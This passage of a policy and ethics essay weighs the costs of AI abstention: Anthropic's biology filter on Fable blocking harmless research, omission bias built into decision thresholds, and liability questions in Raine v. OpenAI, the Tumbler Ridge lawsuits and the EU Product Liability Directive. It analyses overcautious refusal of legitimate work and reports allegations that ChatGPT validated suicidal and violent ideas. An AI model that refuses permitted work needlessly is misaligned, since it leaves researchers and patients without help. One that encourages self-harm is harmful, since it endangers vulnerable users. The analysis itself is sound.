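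The reduction matters most in long conversations. Anthropic stores text that a model has already processed and charges 10% of the base input price to reuse it. A second model has to process the text from scratch, which normally costs 125% or 200% of the base price, depending on how long Anthropic stores it. After a block, Anthropic charges the 10% rate instead. For a 100,000-token conversation, the developer pays for the equivalent of 10,000 tokens at Opus's base price, rather than 125,000 or 200,000.

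Developers get this discount automatically if they use Anthropic's built-in fallback or its software helpers. Otherwise, their program must claim a credit within five minutes by resending exactly the same conversation, instructions and tools. The built-in fallback was not available at launch through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. The discount doesn't apply if the classifier stops an answer partway through.

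Developers also have to do more work, and Anthropic does not pay for the engineering time. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers must request the fallback on every call, including those made by retry buttons and by any agents the main program starts. If they miss one, users get a refusal there instead of an answer from Opus.

An abstention can cause larger losses than the cost of the tokens. A toxicologist may spend an afternoon rewording a question, get a worse answer from Opus, or drop a line of research that Fable could have helped with. Billing rules that make her second attempt cheaper don't compensate her for any of this. They also don't compensate a patient who might have benefited from that research, because the patient isn't a customer.

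### Weighing the filters against the harm they prevent

The filters exist to protect people who may never have heard of Fable. Anthropic reports that the model outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks in its assessments, and that it could give a malicious user capabilities they could not get elsewhere. The company also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. If the filters prevented an attack, nobody would know who had been saved, and no measure of the filters' accuracy would include those lives.

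To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose the original filter blocked 10 million harmless requests a year and each block cost the user $5 in lost time, a total of $50 million. Suppose also that an engineered pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage. The filter is then worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by more than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose the August update cut the harmless blocks by 85%, saving users $42.5 million a year. The update is worthwhile unless it raises the yearly chance of a pandemic by more than about 1 in 23,500. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk directly. Anthropic reports only having checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

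Five dollars may be a fair estimate of what it costs a student to rephrase a question, but it doesn't include the harm to patients waiting for new drugs. If excluding researchers caused a one-month delay in a treatment that would save 12,000 lives a year, about 1,000 more people would die. The real delay is probably much shorter, because researchers can use Opus 5 or another company's model. Attackers can also look elsewhere, which reduces the filter's benefit, though by less if Anthropic is right that Fable offers help that is unavailable elsewhere.

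I think a broad filter was defensible at launch if Fable is as dangerous as Anthropic's assessments suggest. A pandemic could kill millions of people, whereas most blocked users lost a little time and still got an answer from a fairly good model. Continuing to exclude professional researchers is harder to justify, because their losses grow the longer the exclusion lasts and a company can check who they are. The filter protects everyone, so it seems unfair for biologists and future patients to bear most of the burden.

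Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program reduces this unfairness somewhat. According to Anthropic, the programme gives life science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with filters that allow more biology. Anthropic pays to check applicants, but researchers still have to apply and wait for approval. The programme's description does not mention Fable.

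## Who answers for harm that follows from not acting?

If a treatment arrives a year late because a safety filter kept blocking the toxicologist developing it, some patients will die waiting. Their disease kills them, and few people would say that the filter's designer did more than fail to prevent it. Whether this makes the designer less blameworthy depends partly on whether allowing harm is less bad than doing it, which is an old dispute.

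### Doing harm and allowing it

Philippa Foot defended the distinction between doing harm and allowing it in *Killing and Letting Die* (1985) with a pair of rescues. In the first, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide leaves behind one man who needs help elsewhere. In the second, the man is trapped on the road, and the driver can reach the five only by running him over. Either way one person dies and five live, but most people think the driver may leave him and may not run him over. Foot explains this by arguing that our rights against interference are stronger than our rights to help. By running the man over, the driver would start the events that kill him, rather than letting events already under way run their course as he does in the first case.

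The American philosopher James Rachels argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die. In his example, Smith and Jones each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in planning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Jones only let the boy die, yet he seems no better than Smith. Rachels thought that killing usually looks worse because killers tend to have worse motives than bystanders.

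Shelly Kagan pointed out a weakness in this kind of argument in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). A factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may still matter in another. Jones could have saved the boy with one hand and wanted him dead, while Foot's driver had five other people to save. So letting someone die can be as bad as killing when rescue is easy and the motive is vile, and much less bad when there is a good reason not to help. A company therefore can't excuse itself just by saying it "only" failed to act. How easily it could have acted and why it didn't also matter.

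### Omission bias

People also favour inaction in cases where Foot's argument gives them little reason to. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Someone who wanted only to keep a child alive would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Most respondents set a much lower limit, averaging about 5 among those who were reluctant. A parent with that limit would turn down a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000 and leave the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from the flu.

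Respondents answered much the same way when they decided as policymakers for many children. Some explained that they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine, but not for one from the flu. Respondents became even more reluctant on learning that the vaccine endangered only some vulnerable children. The overall risk was the same and no test could identify those children, so respondents were in effect waiting for information that nobody could get.

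Foot's distinction doesn't justify the parents' reluctance to vaccinate. In her example, a driver may not kill one person to save five others, but in the vaccine problem the same child faces both risks, and vaccination lowers the child's total risk. Breast screening is similar because the same woman could be harmed by a needless recall or a missed cancer. A request to a chatbot for help with a poison is different. The user would get the benefit and somebody else might die, so the developer has a better moral case for favouring inaction.

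Later studies support some of the findings more than others. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) found little sign of the bias in vaccination decisions when they changed the questions. Baron and Ritov (2004) found it again with revised methods, though some of their respondents leaned towards action. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples, Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman estimated an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The margin of error was wide (0.14 to 0.77), and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. This fits the earlier suspicion that experts who abstain too often are protecting their reputations, since people will probably blame them less for an omission.

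A designer can build the same bias into a machine through the penalties it assigns to errors. Suppose treating a healthy patient and leaving an ill one untreated do equal harm. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the chance of illness is above 50%. A designer who counts harm from acting twice as heavily, much as the reluctant parents did, raises that threshold to 67%. The machine then leaves every patient with a 60% chance of illness untreated.

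### Is designing a machine to abstain an act?

Designing a system to abstain is an act in the sense that an engineer writes the cutoff for abstaining, a manager approves it, and both can see beforehand roughly how many cases it will leave undecided. A radiologist who fails to open a file, by contrast, may have forgotten it. James's point that leaving a question open is itself a choice therefore applies even more clearly to the designer than to the doctor.

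It doesn't follow that the designer has *done* the harm. A legislator who votes against a duty to rescue also acts, but has not drowned anyone. Foot treated the distinction between doing and allowing as separate from the one between acts and omissions. In a 1967 essay on abortion, she remarked that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance. He does so by doing nothing, because the audience was relying on him.

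Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993) helps with cases where someone removes a protection. In one example, a worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poison into the water supply, then removes the seal a year later. McMahan says the worker kills the people who then drink the water, even though he had protected them until then. A boy who holds back the sea with his finger in a dike and eventually goes home only lets the flood happen, because his protection needed his continued effort.

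These examples suggest asking what the person would have had without the machine. If a chatbot declines to answer a medical question from someone who had no other source of advice, she is where she was before. If a hospital replaces two radiologists per scan with a machine that defers to an office where nobody is working, it has removed a protection that every patient used to have. Two radiologists reading scans day after day are admittedly more like the boy than the seal, and a hospital may sometimes have to stop providing a service. But it can't stop while letting women believe that somebody is still reading their scans, because that puts it in the position of the missing actor.

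### When the law requires action

Common-law countries such as England and the United States impose no general duty to rescue. A stranger who watches a child drown in a shallow pond has usually broken no law. French and German law, by contrast, make it a crime to leave someone in danger when one could have helped safely.

The common law has exceptions for certain relationships. Parents must protect their children, jailers their prisoners, and railways their passengers. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) extended this duty to people outside the relationship. A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The campus police held him briefly and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the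 likely victim. The state's legislature later limited such claims to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person.

Someone who begins to help can also acquire a duty. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse failed. The Supreme Court said the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but once it did so and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the lamp working or to warn them that it was out. An unlit lighthouse is dangerous because a captain who sees no light concludes that there are no rocks. By the same reasoning, a screening programme should tell a woman if nobody has read her scan.

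Courts may be unable to make a public authority do the job a statute gives it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the US Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to ration its staff among many possible violations, and that it generally does not use coercive power against anyone when it declines to act. The presumption does not apply if a statute sets guidelines for enforcement, and the Court left open whether it would apply to an agency that had abdicated its responsibilities altogether.

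The reasoning about coercion covers only the company or official whom the agency leaves alone. For the people the agency was meant to protect, inaction can be as serious as a bad decision and much harder to challenge.

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states and EU institutions challenge another institution's failure to act when the treaties require it to. They must first call on the institution to act. If it has not defined its position within two months, they have another two months to take it to court. Individuals can use the procedure only in a narrower set of cases. A refusal counts as a position, so the institution can end its failure to act by refusing, but a claimant may be able to challenge the refusal under a different article.

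Sweden used the procedure against the European Commission, which had missed a December 2013 deadline for setting criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission argued that it needed to study the likely effects first. In 2015 the EU's General Court rejected this argument because the deadline was clear and the Commission could not suspend it to gather more evidence. A similar rule would be appropriate for the lender in an earlier example that keeps unwanted applicants under review. After a fixed period, the law could treat an undecided application as a refusal, which the applicant could then contest.

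### Following one deferred scan

Suppose a hospital uses a system like the Dutch one. The system cannot read a woman's scan with confidence, so it puts the scan in a queue for the radiologists. The hospital has left a post unfilled, so nobody opens the scan for nine months, and by then her cancer has spread.

| Who | What they decided | What they can say in their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The cutoff, and what happens to a scan after the machine defers it | The machine correctly reported that it was unsure |
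| Hospital | To buy the system, and how many radiologists to employ | The system had passed its tests, and hospital policy was to read every scan within two weeks |
| Radiologist | Which scans to open first | She worked through the queue as fast as she safely could |

Each defence may be true, because the developer didn't choose the staffing, the hospital didn't choose the cutoff, and the radiologist chose neither. But nobody answers for the nine months if each party answers only for its own step.

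*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, gives a more general reason to expect such gaps. We hold people responsible for what a machine does if they could predict and control its behavior. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argued that blaming either would be unfair, so society must give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

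His argument fits some confident mistakes better than it fits abstention. Nobody can predict which women's scans the system will defer, but anyone who read the Dutch results would expect it to defer about 62% of scans, and a hospital can work out how many readings that will require. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that responsibility gaps are not inevitable and depend on human choices about how to develop and use a technology. In this case, people chose the threshold and the staffing, which together created the danger. The hospital was best placed to see both figures, so it seems fair to hold it mainly responsible. It also seems fair to ask why the developer built a queue that raised no alarm when a scan went unread.

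Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The radiologist might instead have opened the scan at the end of a long shift of hard cases and wrongly cleared it, which would put her name on the decision. In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones," the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses that term for people in this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of a technology she had little control over.

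One of Elish's cases began with an abstention. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They had little practice flying by hand at that altitude and were confused about what was happening. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the designers had built a system that flew the plane until flying became hard, then handed it over without warning.

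Even if a court finds somebody at fault for delaying treatment, the claim may fail because the patient cannot prove that the delay harmed her. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor negligently told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. The mistake delayed his cancer treatment by nine months and cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. Because his original chance was below 50%, he would probably not have been cured even without the delay, and the majority would not award damages for a lost chance.

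If a badly staffed queue did the same to 1,000 patients, about 170 would die or lose their health because of it, but no individual patient could show that she was probably one of them. A regulator looking at all 1,000 could see the harm, which is a good reason not to leave policing systems that withhold judgments to individual lawsuits.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Two disputes over ChatGPT are testing how courts will apply these ideas. In one, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness).

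The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life and validated his most destructive thoughts, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. They also fault OpenAI for not blocking conversations about self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for these conversations.

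OpenAI denies the allegations. In its answer, quoted by Hindustan Times, it says that, to the extent anything can be called a cause of the death, Adam's misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm.

No trial has tested either account. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, joined the case with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge took charge of the group. OpenAI supported joining the cases, and Adam's father opposed it. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither step decided whether ChatGPT was defective or contributed to Adam's death.

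A refusal alone might not have protected a boy like the Raines' son. A chatbot that says it can't discuss suicide and stops there leaves the user alone with the danger, which may be as bad as giving a poor answer. It would be better for the chatbot to refer the user to a person who can help. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it was working on making emergency services easier to reach.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

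On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June for violent content and had not told the police. She opened a second account and kept using the service. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

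In this report's terms, OpenAI refused to serve the user but did not defer her case to anyone who could act on it. The ban dealt with the company's part in whatever she was planning but did nothing to protect the people she might attack.

Survivors, victims' families, the school district and the province have filed 41 lawsuits in federal court in California. The table separates what OpenAI admits from what the plaintiffs have yet to prove.

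| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's system flagged the account, and the company banned it without telling the police | Admitted |
| The attacker then used a second account | Admitted |
| Staff who reviewed the chats thought the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities | Alleged |
| Company leaders overruled them to protect its reputation | Alleged; OpenAI says the case fell below its threshold for a referral |
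| ChatGPT reinforced her violent ideas | Alleged |
| A call to the police could have prevented the attack | Alleged |
| OpenAI had a legal duty to warn | Disputed, with no ruling as of 5 December 2026 |

OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was an "imminent and credible" risk, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Some complaints name the person they hold responsible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports a claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, but Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

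The main legal question is whether any exception to the no-duty rule applies. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes the arguments. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues from the duty that California imposes on psychotherapists, because ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company made a similar no-duty argument over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

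The lack of a licence looks like a weak moral defence, since a person can confide in a chatbot whether or not the state has licensed it. It is harder to say whether anyone could have identified a victim. OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school and that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The duty to take care when undertaking a rescue may not help the plaintiffs much either, because the people of Tumbler Ridge did not know that OpenAI was reviewing violent chats and so could not rely on those reviews as sailors relied on the lighthouse.

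A broad duty to warn would also cause harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content and 10 of them belong to people planning an attack. Reporting every flagged account would report 99,990 people to the police who were writing thrillers, venting or asking about the news. If the law instead punished companies only for ignoring threats they had noticed, some might stop looking. Clifford criticized a shipowner for similar behavior, avoiding an inspection of his ship. The allegation about the reviewers matters so much because, if true, it would put this account in the much smaller group that trained staff had read and thought dangerous.

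British Columbia also argues that OpenAI was free to alert the authorities. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* notes that the company's privacy policy allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public, but did not require it to. This weakens privacy as an excuse for not reporting, though it doesn't by itself create a duty to report.

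The province must also show that a warning would have made a difference. It alleges in its complaint that a single telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so whether a warning would have helped depends on what the police would have done with the information and how long they would have kept acting on it.

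On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the chat logs made public, according to Barrie 360's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT chats* (2026). She withheld passages about making weapons. She was ruling on public access to court records, not on who was at fault. She was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia on 17 December. The province's privacy commissioner is investigating separately, and OpenAI is challenging the commissioner's order to hand over documents, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

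OpenAI says that since the attack it has improved how it assesses and escalates threats and how it detects people who return after a ban (Engadget, *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*). These changes show that the company could have done more, but they don't prove that its earlier practice was negligent.

### Europe's new product liability rules

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service and not a product, which would defeat the product-defect claims. That argument would be weak under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software, including AI, as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took every care. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and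 it covers products that reach the market after that date.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 lists what a court must consider when deciding this. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the list includes any failure to fulfil that purpose. The manufacturer of a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the alarm merely failed to act.

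An AI system that monitors hospital patients for sepsis would probably fall under this rule. If it stops giving warnings because the data are unlike its training data, and doesn't alert the nurses, a patient would have a strong argument that the system is defective. If it displays "not monitoring this patient" and sounds a tone, the patient's case is much weaker, because the nurses can take over. Abstaining openly therefore helps the patient and gives the manufacturer some legal protection. A general disclaimer in the manual would protect the manufacturer much less, since a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

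Chatbot refusals are harder to fit under the Directive. Preventing damage is not a general chatbot's main purpose, and people it refuses can often ask elsewhere. The Directive also excludes information as such. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the older rules, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer or refusal is more like the newspaper's advice or the operation of a machine.

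Claimants will find it easier to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. For a system that abstains, the important evidence would include the cutoff for abstaining, the abstention rate and a record of what happened to each deferred case.

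The Directive also partly counters the moral crumple zone. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation. If a developer's defective system failed to mark a scan as urgent and a radiologist then misread it, the radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, though the developer might try to recover some of the money afterwards.

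But the woman whose scan sat unread for nine months may get little from these rules. If the machine flagged the scan properly and the hospital had nobody to read it, there may be no defect. She could argue that a manufacturer should foresee understaffed hospitals and build in an alarm for unread scans, but no court has yet ruled on such a claim under the new Directive. Otherwise she would have to sue the hospital for negligence under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such negligence claims easier to prove when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025. A loan applicant whose application stays under review indefinitely has no claim under the Directive either, because it covers death, injury, psychological harm and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination.
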